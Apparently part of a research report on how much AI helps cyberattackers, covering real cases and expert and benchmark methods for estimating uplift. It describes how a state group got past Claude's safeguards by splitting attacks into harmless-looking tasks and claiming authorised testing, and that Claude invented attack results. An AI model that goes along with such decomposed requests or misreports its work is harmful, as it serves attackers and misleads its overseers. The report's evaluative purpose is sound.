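Reports of real attacks contain good evidence about which parts of the work the attackers did and which parts AI did. They don't show how much AI added, because nobody knows what the same attackers would have achieved without it. Trials and contests can compare people with and without AI, but they study volunteers rather than criminals and spies with real targets.

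AI can help attackers carry out attacks they couldn't before, speed up attacks they could already carry out, or attack more targets. The four attackers in this table differ in skill. The last column is an untested judgment.

| Attacker | Person's part | AI's part | Probably possible without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller, 2025 | Product idea, pricing, advertising | The difficult code | Reselling other people's ransomware |
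| Firewall attacker, 2026 | Goal, running standard tools | Plans, scripts, commands | Many of the same first break-ins, less afterwards |
| Hacktivist, 2026 | Political targets, direction | Much of the programming and attack work | Unclear |
| State-sponsored group, 2025 | Targets, attack framework, approvals | Most of the hands-on work | The same attacks with more staff |

### Two attackers of limited skill

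Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one of the clearest cases of AI giving someone a new ability. A seller in the UK offered ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Claude wrote the encryption and the code that evades security software. Anthropic judged that the seller could not write or repair either without help.

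The seller could probably have entered the trade anyway, because criminals were renting out ready-made ransomware long before chatbots existed. AI let the seller offer a new product. Anthropic doesn't report how many people bought it or whether any buyer used it, so the case is evidence of uplift in writing malware but not in breaking into anything.

Anthropic also found a Russian-speaking developer who relied heavily on Claude to write malware but knew a lot about the inner workings of Windows. This person could presumably have written the malware by hand, so Claude mainly saved time. Samples appeared on a public malware-scanning site within two hours of Claude generating the code.

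AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) has better evidence about the attacker's skill, because the attacker left plans, notes and source code on an unprotected server. The attacker, a Russian-speaking person or small group, got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026, using commercial AI services to write step-by-step attack plans and many of the tools.

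The attacker's notes record repeated failures. AWS found that the attacker largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks, often because the target had installed security updates or closed the service the attack needed. When the AI's plan didn't fit the network, the attacker couldn't fix it or think of another, and moved on to an easier victim. The attacker still stole complete password databases from several organisations and targeted backup servers, a common step before ransomware.

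The figure of 600 firewalls probably overstates what AI contributed. The attacker got in by trying common passwords on login pages that were open to the internet, which scripts could do long before AI. This attacker could run standard hacking tools and might have got into many of the same firewalls without AI. AI should add more once the attacker is inside, because every network is different and somebody has to decide what to do next, but this attacker did worst at that stage. AWS believes that an operation of this size would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team, and the number of custom tools supports that view better than the number of firewalls does.

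### A state-sponsored group

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a much more capable attacker. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, gave approval before Claude moved from surveying a network to attacking it, and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

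A large share of the work doesn't necessarily mean a large uplift. If people still do 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff can handle at most five to ten times as many targets. The real gain was probably smaller, for three reasons:

- Anthropic based its estimate partly on the number and pace of requests, and an agent may take hundreds of steps over something an expert would do in a few.
- The estimate seems to leave out the work of building the attack framework.
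- Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. A group with these resources could probably have carried them out by hand, but it would have needed more people or more time.

Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups may now be able to run attacks of this kind. The case is weak evidence for that, because the group supplied skills that a novice would lack. It built software that divided each attack into harmless-looking tasks, and it persuaded Claude that the work was authorised security testing.

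### After the framework became a free download

By July 2026, anyone could download ARTEX, a free framework of this kind. It takes a goal written in ordinary language and has a team of agents pursue it with whichever language model the user connects. Its developer said it was for authorised testing and withdrew it in October, but copies and a commercial version remain available, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026).

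The security company Check Point examined criminals' ARTEX installations. In one campaign, the agents produced over 400,000 messages on 292 targets, and the attacker sent no instructions after the initial setup (Mousicos, 2026, *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals*). The attacker clearly delegated work on a large scale, though the agents did not necessarily break into all 292 targets.

Skilled attackers use ARTEX too. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarises a report by the security company CrowdStrike on a China-linked group active since 2021. One operator directed agents against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The agents switched routes when blocked and avoided machines with security monitoring software.

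This is stronger evidence than the 600-firewall case that AI helps attackers operate at a larger scale. A script can try passwords at 200 organisations overnight, but it can't work out how to proceed inside each different network. The group had been active for years before ARTEX existed, so the most likely gain was that one person could attack more organisations at once.

The FBI also says that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. This is plausible, since agents solved all of RAND's challenges with instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge. But an established group ran the best-described ARTEX campaign, so the unskilled attacker mentioned earlier, who broke into 14 companies by leaving most of the work to Claude and Codex, is a more direct example of what a novice can do.

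Attackers mostly ran ARTEX with DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and rarely refuse when the user describes the work as penetration testing. Yu and colleagues gave their penetration testers a model from the same family, so their experiment may be a better guide to the attacks of late 2026 than GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy. The hacking cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, also involved only its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The known attacks therefore can't show how much the best models would help an attacker who got hold of them without safeguards.

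### Familiar methods and some new flaws

The US cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to numerous attacks that used ARTEX and similar frameworks. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) concludes that these tools help attackers work faster, hit more victims and try a wider variety of routes, but don't change their methods or the weaknesses they target. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026), a round-up of security companies' research, comes to a similar conclusion.

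Anthropic agrees that the attacks in its 2026 report are familiar, but two of them are less clearly so. In one, a lone French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, and the attack worked on at least four sites. At least 14 of the 42 organisations that the hacktivist tracked as targets suffered a break-in.

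The other case involved a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates. Its agents searched network equipment for unknown flaws around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. These may be new examples of familiar kinds of flaw, but defenders can't install an update for a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't know about.

It is hard to tell whether AI gave these people new abilities or made them faster. Anthropic presents the hacktivist as an example of AI turning low-level activists into serious attackers, but gives no evidence of what this person could do before using AI. One of the students had interned at a security company, so AI probably helped in that case partly by speeding up the work.

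### Defences that still worked

Ordinary defences stopped some attackers who had AI. Security updates and closed services defeated the firewall attacker. The FBI reports that protective software blocked some attempts by ARTEX agents to move between machines. It also reports that the agents generate a lot of suspicious traffic. That traffic may set off alarms, but the FBI warns that defenders have little time to react. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

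Criminals can choose easier targets, so a lack of break-ins at well-defended organisations would not be enough to show that AI is useless against them. The firewall attacker's notes are more informative because they record failed attempts. But they date from early 2026, when the attacker was following written plans, and an agent that tries another route on its own might have got further in the same networks.

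### The decisions people kept

In Anthropic's 2026 cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In an extortion case from its 2025 report, Claude helped with that last step too. One criminal used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month. Claude decided which data to take, analysed the victims' finances to suggest a ransom, and wrote notes demanding $75,000 to $500,000. The case is evidence that AI can help attackers seek money from their victims, which cyber ranges don't test, but Anthropic doesn't report whether any victim paid.

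The criminal was probably not a novice. They had given Claude a file of preferred attack methods, which suggests some experience, although another AI could have written the file.

More autonomous attacks were not always more harmful. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins of 2026.

### Why case reports can't measure uplift

Case reports never include H, the attacker's success rate without AI, and often don't include T, the rate with it. AWS counted the firewalls the attacker got into but not the ones the attacker tried, so T is unknown. Anthropic's 2026 report uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm an attacker does with AI than without it, and considers speed, scale and depth. But it doesn't measure the harm the same attackers would have done without AI.

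The reported cases are also not a representative sample. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable, not typical, and it can't see what attackers do with other companies' models or with open models on their own machines. AWS could study the firewall attacker closely because that person had left files exposed, and a more careful attacker might have escaped notice. Novices who try AI and fail are unlikely to appear in any report. If 20 novices broke into companies with AI's help, investigators might write the same 20 reports whether 40 had tried (a 50% success rate) or 10,000 had (0.2%).

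Investigators also have to infer skill from traces. A programmer who prefers to let Claude write the code may leave much the same record as someone who can't program at all. Investigators can learn more from failures, which show what the person does when the AI's answer doesn't work. Sometimes there is no suspect to assess. When the FBI warned on 5 December 2026 of AI-enabled attacks on governments and companies, it did not identify the people responsible (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). It is also unclear how common such attacks are. A CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

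Many of the organisations that publish these reports have something to gain from them. Check Point sells security products, and Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) says that AI "now runs the operation", which is more dramatic than CISA's description. Anthropic benefits if its model looks capable and its investigators look vigilant, though it also has reason to play down harm done with its product. Anthropic's statement that Claude invented results is more credible because it makes the model look worse.

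Several reports can also rest on a single measurement. The FBI's figure of over 1,600 exposed ARTEX installations probably comes from the 1,608 reported in Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026), so the two figures don't confirm each other. Some exposed installations belong to researchers and authorised testers, as ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes, so the figure is not a count of criminals.

### What a single case can establish

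One well-documented case can show that a form of uplift occurs, but not how often it occurs or how large it is. The evidence is strongest for scale, because it depends least on guesses about the attacker's skill. One person, however skilled, could not write 400,000 messages about 292 targets, or work through more than 200 organisations' networks by hand in 11 days.

It is harder to judge how much AI speeds up attacks, since some skilled attackers could take over a network within hours before they had it. The evidence that AI lets people carry out attacks they couldn't manage alone depends on inferences about their own abilities. The cases of the ransomware seller and the firewall attacker make it likely that this happens, but the seller's case would look different if he or she had hidden a programming background, and ready-made tools could account for much of what the firewall attacker did.

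Security companies could get closer to a measurement by studying groups they already follow. For example, CrowdStrike could compare how many organisations the China-linked group attacked and broke into each month before and after it adopted ARTEX. This would not replace a control group, because changes in staff, targets or detection could also affect the numbers. But it would provide rough estimates of H and T for real attackers, who can't be recruited for a trial.

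## How experts and AI companies turn agent scores into estimates of uplift

A company deciding whether to release a model usually has agent scores, but it often needs to know how much more damage people could do with the model. Some researchers ask experts to estimate how the two are related, some look for the parts of an attack that take the most resources, and some treat the score itself as a measure of uplift.

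### Asking experts what a score is worth

Murray and colleagues built nine models of attacks, each with its own kind of attacker, target and method. The attacks range in difficulty from an amateur redirecting a company's invoice payments to a state agency stealing weapon designs from a defence contractor. The other models cover data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity networks.

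Each model divides the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do. The researchers first used data from governments, police and security companies to estimate the chance of passing each step without real help from AI. The chance of success is again the product of the chances at each step. Here the steps need not be independent, because each estimate assumes the attacker has passed the step before.

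The researchers then needed to know how these chances would change if attackers had an AI with a given score. They used two benchmarks, Cybench, a set of CTF challenges, and BountyBench, a set of real flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to report them. They ranked the tasks in each by difficulty and described an AI by the hardest task it could solve. For example, they would ask an expert to suppose that a ransomware group had an AI that could solve a certain task and all the easier ones, and then to estimate the group's chance of getting into a company.

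Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. They used a Delphi process, in which experts give estimates separately (and usually anonymously), learn what the others think, and then estimate again. These experts also discussed their estimates in an online workshop between the two rounds. For each answer, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Each expert was asked for 50 such answers per round, one for each of ten quantities at each of five levels of AI.

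Repeating this for the other eight models would have taken too long, so Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates, prompting it to answer as five different security specialists.

### One attack, from score to damage

The ransomware model assumes ten criminal groups of about ten people, each making 200 attempts a year on small companies. This table shows the chance of passing each step. The figures with AI are the simulated experts' most likely values.

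| Step | Without AI | With AI at the best scores of 2025 | With AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting data and blocking recovery | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Four other steps combined | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Whole attack | 6.4% | 10% | 13% |

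The last row is a simple multiplication that leaves the four other steps unchanged. Murray and colleagues define efficacy uplift as

expected chance of success with AI ÷ expected chance of success without AI

which is the ratio T/H from the start of this report. Here it is about 1.6 at the 2025 scores and 2.1 for an AI that solves both benchmarks. These are rough figures. The researchers' own results come from drawing 100,000 random samples from the full range of each estimate, because multiplying the most likely values gives misleading totals when the ranges are lopsided.

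No single step improves by more than 11 percentage points at the 2025 scores, but small gains at five steps combine. AI also raises the most likely number of groups from 10 to 12 and each group's attempts from 200 to 215 a year. Successful attacks would therefore rise from 128 a year to more than 260. At about $0.8 million each, yearly damage would rise from $102 million to about $210 million.

Such a figure is very uncertain. In the simulated experts' estimates for the 2025 scores, the 5th percentile is $9 million and the 95th is $1.7 billion.

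### Where the link is weakest

The first problem is turning a score into a level of difficulty. On BountyBench, the best agent had solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 from easiest to hardest. Murray and colleagues added up these ranks to get 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113. They therefore treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of those.

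The estimates at this level therefore describe an AI that can do all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, while the real agent did a few of each. A criminal might well prefer the real agent. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect, and any method that puts AI agents on a single scale would have trouble with their uneven abilities.

The benchmarks also have little to do with some steps. The researchers used Cybench to estimate how much AI would help with ransom negotiations, partly because it includes cryptography, which at least relates to how well an attacker encrypts a victim's files. The human experts disagreed a lot about this step. Some thought a strong AI would be more persuasive, especially for criminals writing in a foreign language. Others replied that victims decide according to company policy, and that police negotiators would outclass the AI.

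Nine people are also too few to average out odd answers. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the figure without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI.

The simulated experts' estimates of probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts therefore expected much larger increases in total damage, sometimes more than ten times as large. Close agreement is easier to reach on probabilities, because a chance that starts at 80% has little room to rise, while the number of attackers has no upper limit.

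Trials can't measure the number of attackers, but experts can help explain what limits it. Several said the main obstacle to joining an established ransomware operation isn't technical. LockBit, for example, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. AI that writes better code doesn't remove that obstacle, although some experts thought newcomers could work without joining an operation by using old ransomware code.

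Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers from their models for decisions. The models are more useful for finding out what people disagree about. Two experts who give different totals can see whether they differ over break-ins, the number of criminals or the size of ransoms, and then look for evidence on that point.

### Whether attackers with less skill gain more

In the nine models, efficacy uplift was not strongly related to the attacker's skill. This seems at first to conflict with some experiments in which AI narrowed the gap between skill levels, such as the reverse engineering study, where only the less experienced group clearly improved.

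The conflict is probably not real, because the models weren't designed to isolate the effect of attackers' skill. The amateur sends fraudulent emails to small companies, while the state agency attacks a defence contractor with malware that keeps rewriting itself. If AI helps the amateur more, that could be because the amateur lacks skill or because language models are good at writing emails. The phishing model showed the largest increase in total damage at the 2025 scores, which the simulated experts attributed partly to AI's ability to write personalised messages.

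Experiments avoid this problem by giving everyone the same tasks. Murray and colleagues could do something similar by modelling the same attack twice, once with an amateur and once with a professional group. Their existing pairs of models vary the target instead. For ransomware, they found no clear sign that AI would lead the same kind of group to attack larger companies. In the sabotage models, AI increased the number of attackers more for large electricity networks than for small ones, but successful attacks on the large networks rose less.

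Some of the results for skilled attackers also look like artefacts of the simulated experts. In the state espionage model, expected damage was lower with 2025 AI than without AI. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled operators, which is possible. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, and that alone can lower an average by cutting off the high values. The lack of a pattern across the nine models is therefore weak evidence against skill levelling.

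### Looking for the expensive steps

Google DeepMind proposed a different method, which starts from the cost of an attack, measured in time, labour, required knowledge, and the difficulty of repeating the attack on more targets. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main danger is a sudden fall in the cost of steps that used to hold attackers back. The researchers studied over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in attacks, chose seven typical attack chains, and looked for the bottlenecks in each.

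Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack takes 100 hours, of which 70 go on finding a flaw and 5 on writing a convincing email. If a step takes up a share f of the cost and AI makes it k times cheaper, the new cost as a share of the old is

1 − f + f/k

Making the search for a flaw ten times faster cuts the attack from 100 hours to 37, while speeding up the email by the same factor cuts it only to 95.5. An agent could therefore score very well on email writing and hardly change what attackers can do.

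The formula also shows why the analysis needs regular updates. Once the search takes only 7 hours, the other 30 hours make up most of the total, so shortening the search further has little effect. Rodriguez and colleagues compare their set of attack chains to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation, which also has to be updated as people's habits change.

An attacker who doesn't know how to do a step may never complete it, however many hours they spend. If AI supplies the missing knowledge, the attack goes from impossible to possible, and the formula can't express that change. Novices are often in this situation, while experts are more likely to save hours.

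Rodriguez and colleagues wrote 50 new challenges covering different phases of an attack and gave them to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. It solved 12, including six of the eight easy ones and none of the 12 hard ones. These scores are now out of date. The researchers also found that existing tests concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected how attackers avoid detection and keep their access, and this finding has held up better. Irregular later found that GPT-6 Astra did far worse at evasion than at network attacks, which suggests that evasion was worth testing.

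Even with the right steps chosen, the challenges measured what the model did alone rather than uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded from the model's failures that it couldn't significantly assist with high-impact attacks, but a model that can't finish a challenge may still save time for someone who can. Agent tests usually report a success rate but not how long people take, so researchers can't use the earlier formula to estimate the time saved.

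### What companies promise to measure and what they measure

Several companies' thresholds concern how much a model helps people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two levels of risk. At the first, a model gives meaningful technical help with known kinds of attack but still depends on a person for large operations. At the second, it runs operations entirely by itself and develops new methods.

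Anthropic placed Mythos 5 at the first level. The evidence in the card's cyber section comes from four benchmarks of the model working alone (ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, CyberGym and a test of exploits for the Firefox browser) and from outside tests by UK AISI. The section lists no trial comparing people with and without the model. For two later models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again cites ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz and the Firefox test, and adds ExploitGym.

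Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, lists two uplift trials for biology, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario. Its cyber section lists none, although Anthropic withheld the model from general release largely because of its hacking skill.

The difference has a reasonable explanation. A chatbot can't do lab work, so a person has to take part in any biological attack that needs a laboratory. In hacking, an agent can do the whole job, and a computer can check the result. But many attackers still work alongside an agent, and none of these tests measures how well the two do together.

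The Firefox test is more informative than most about how a model could help experts. The model receives crashes that an earlier model found and has to work out which ones it can turn into a working attack. Since testers supply the first part of the job, success shows that the model could take over a difficult middle step from an expert who can do the rest. It doesn't show how much time the expert would save, and the test leaves out some of the browser's normal defences.

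Anthropic did ask about uplift in another part of the Mythos Preview card, where it surveyed its technical staff on how much more productive the model made them compared with having no AI. The average answer was about four times. Anthropic could ask security researchers the same question, but it should treat their answers with caution, because in Meta's trial people's opinions of how much the AI had helped them were a poor guide to the time they had saved.

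OpenAI's tests fit its thresholds better in one respect. Its highest level, "Critical", depends on what a model can do "without human intervention", and an agent test is the right way to check that. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 below Critical because the model couldn't complete autonomous attacks on hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra later became the first model to reach Critical, according to OpenAI (2026). The lower level, "High", can also depend on how much a model helps people, so a model that can't attack alone could still be rated High.

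### Two meanings of "no uplift"

Anthropic concludes from its hacking tests, not from measurements of users, that Fable 5 gives no cyber uplift over an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 has safeguards that detect requests about hacking and, on most interfaces, pass them to Opus 4.8. The safeguards consistently intervened in the tests, so the two models performed almost identically.

This argument is sound for requests that the safeguards catch, because a person who asks Fable 5 for an attack and gets Opus 4.8's answer gains nothing from the newer model. The argument is weaker for people who divide their work into ordinary programming questions, since Che and colleagues found that models rarely refused harmful tasks divided this way. Attackers could then benefit from Fable 5's better programming without triggering the safeguards. Anthropic reports that the safeguards are extremely difficult to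 break, but a trial with participants would also show what help people get without breaking them.

The comparison also has the boiling-frog problem described earlier, because it leaves out the uplift that Opus 4.8 already gives over having no AI.

### Treating CTF scores as uplift

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) openly infer uplift from agent scores in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory. They separate the risk that AI helps a human attacker from the risk that it attacks by itself. To measure the first, they chose CTF challenges, because they reasoned that these correspond to the separate skills an attack requires, and ran agents on Cybench. No person took part, so the test measured A, the same quantity that a test of autonomous attack measures, but on shorter tasks.

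The agents solved many easy and medium challenges, often on the first try, but rarely recovered from an error. Agents like these might help an expert who can correct the error, but a novice would be stuck at the same point. The overall score doesn't distinguish these two cases, so it is risky to infer uplift from it.

The main argument for using agent scores anyway is that testers can run an agent on a new model within days, repeat the test hundreds of times and let others check it. A trial needs new participants each time, and the models in RAND's trial were nine months old by the time it was published. Murray and colleagues add that trials can only measure existing AI, whereas experts can estimate the effect of a score that no model has reached.

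RAND concluded from its retest that scores also become a fair guide to novice uplift once agents finish whole tasks, because novices can then delegate the work to the agents.

However, a low score is a poor reason to rule out uplift. The agent in Yu and colleagues' experiment failed to reach the internal networks alone but helped many penetration testers reach them. Scores are least reliable when companies use them to show that a model is below an uplift threshold.

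A benchmark also stops distinguishing between models once they solve all of its tasks. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 35 Cybench challenges, and it solved every one in all ten attempts. That puts it at the top of the scale for each step that Murray and colleagues tied to Cybench, so any stronger model would get the same estimate. The experts would have to redo their estimates with harder tasks to tell such models apart.

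### Making human studies routine

Aguirre and colleagues recommend that studies of people working with AI become a standard part of cyber assessments, and that regulators require developers to report uplift. They also want common benchmarks for uplift so that results can be compared across studies. Murray and colleagues agree that controlled trials would be the ideal evidence, but consider them too expensive or impossible in some cases.

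New models appear every few months, so running occasional trials to check what agent scores mean would be more realistic than running one for every release. If these trials measured H, A and T separately for novices and experts, researchers would know how much uplift went with a given score on those tasks, and could use that relationship to interpret agent tests until the next trial. They would need to check the relationship again whenever people started using AI in a new way, as happened when agents replaced chatbots.

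Trials can't check everything that experts estimate. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to confirm the ransomware model's estimate that AI raises the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 61%. It would need more than 700 in each group to confirm that AI raises the chance of the whole attack succeeding from 6.4% to 10%. Yu and colleagues needed only 20 in each group because they found such a large effect. Trials are therefore most useful for the steps where experts expect AI to make a big difference, or where one expert expects a big difference and another expects none.
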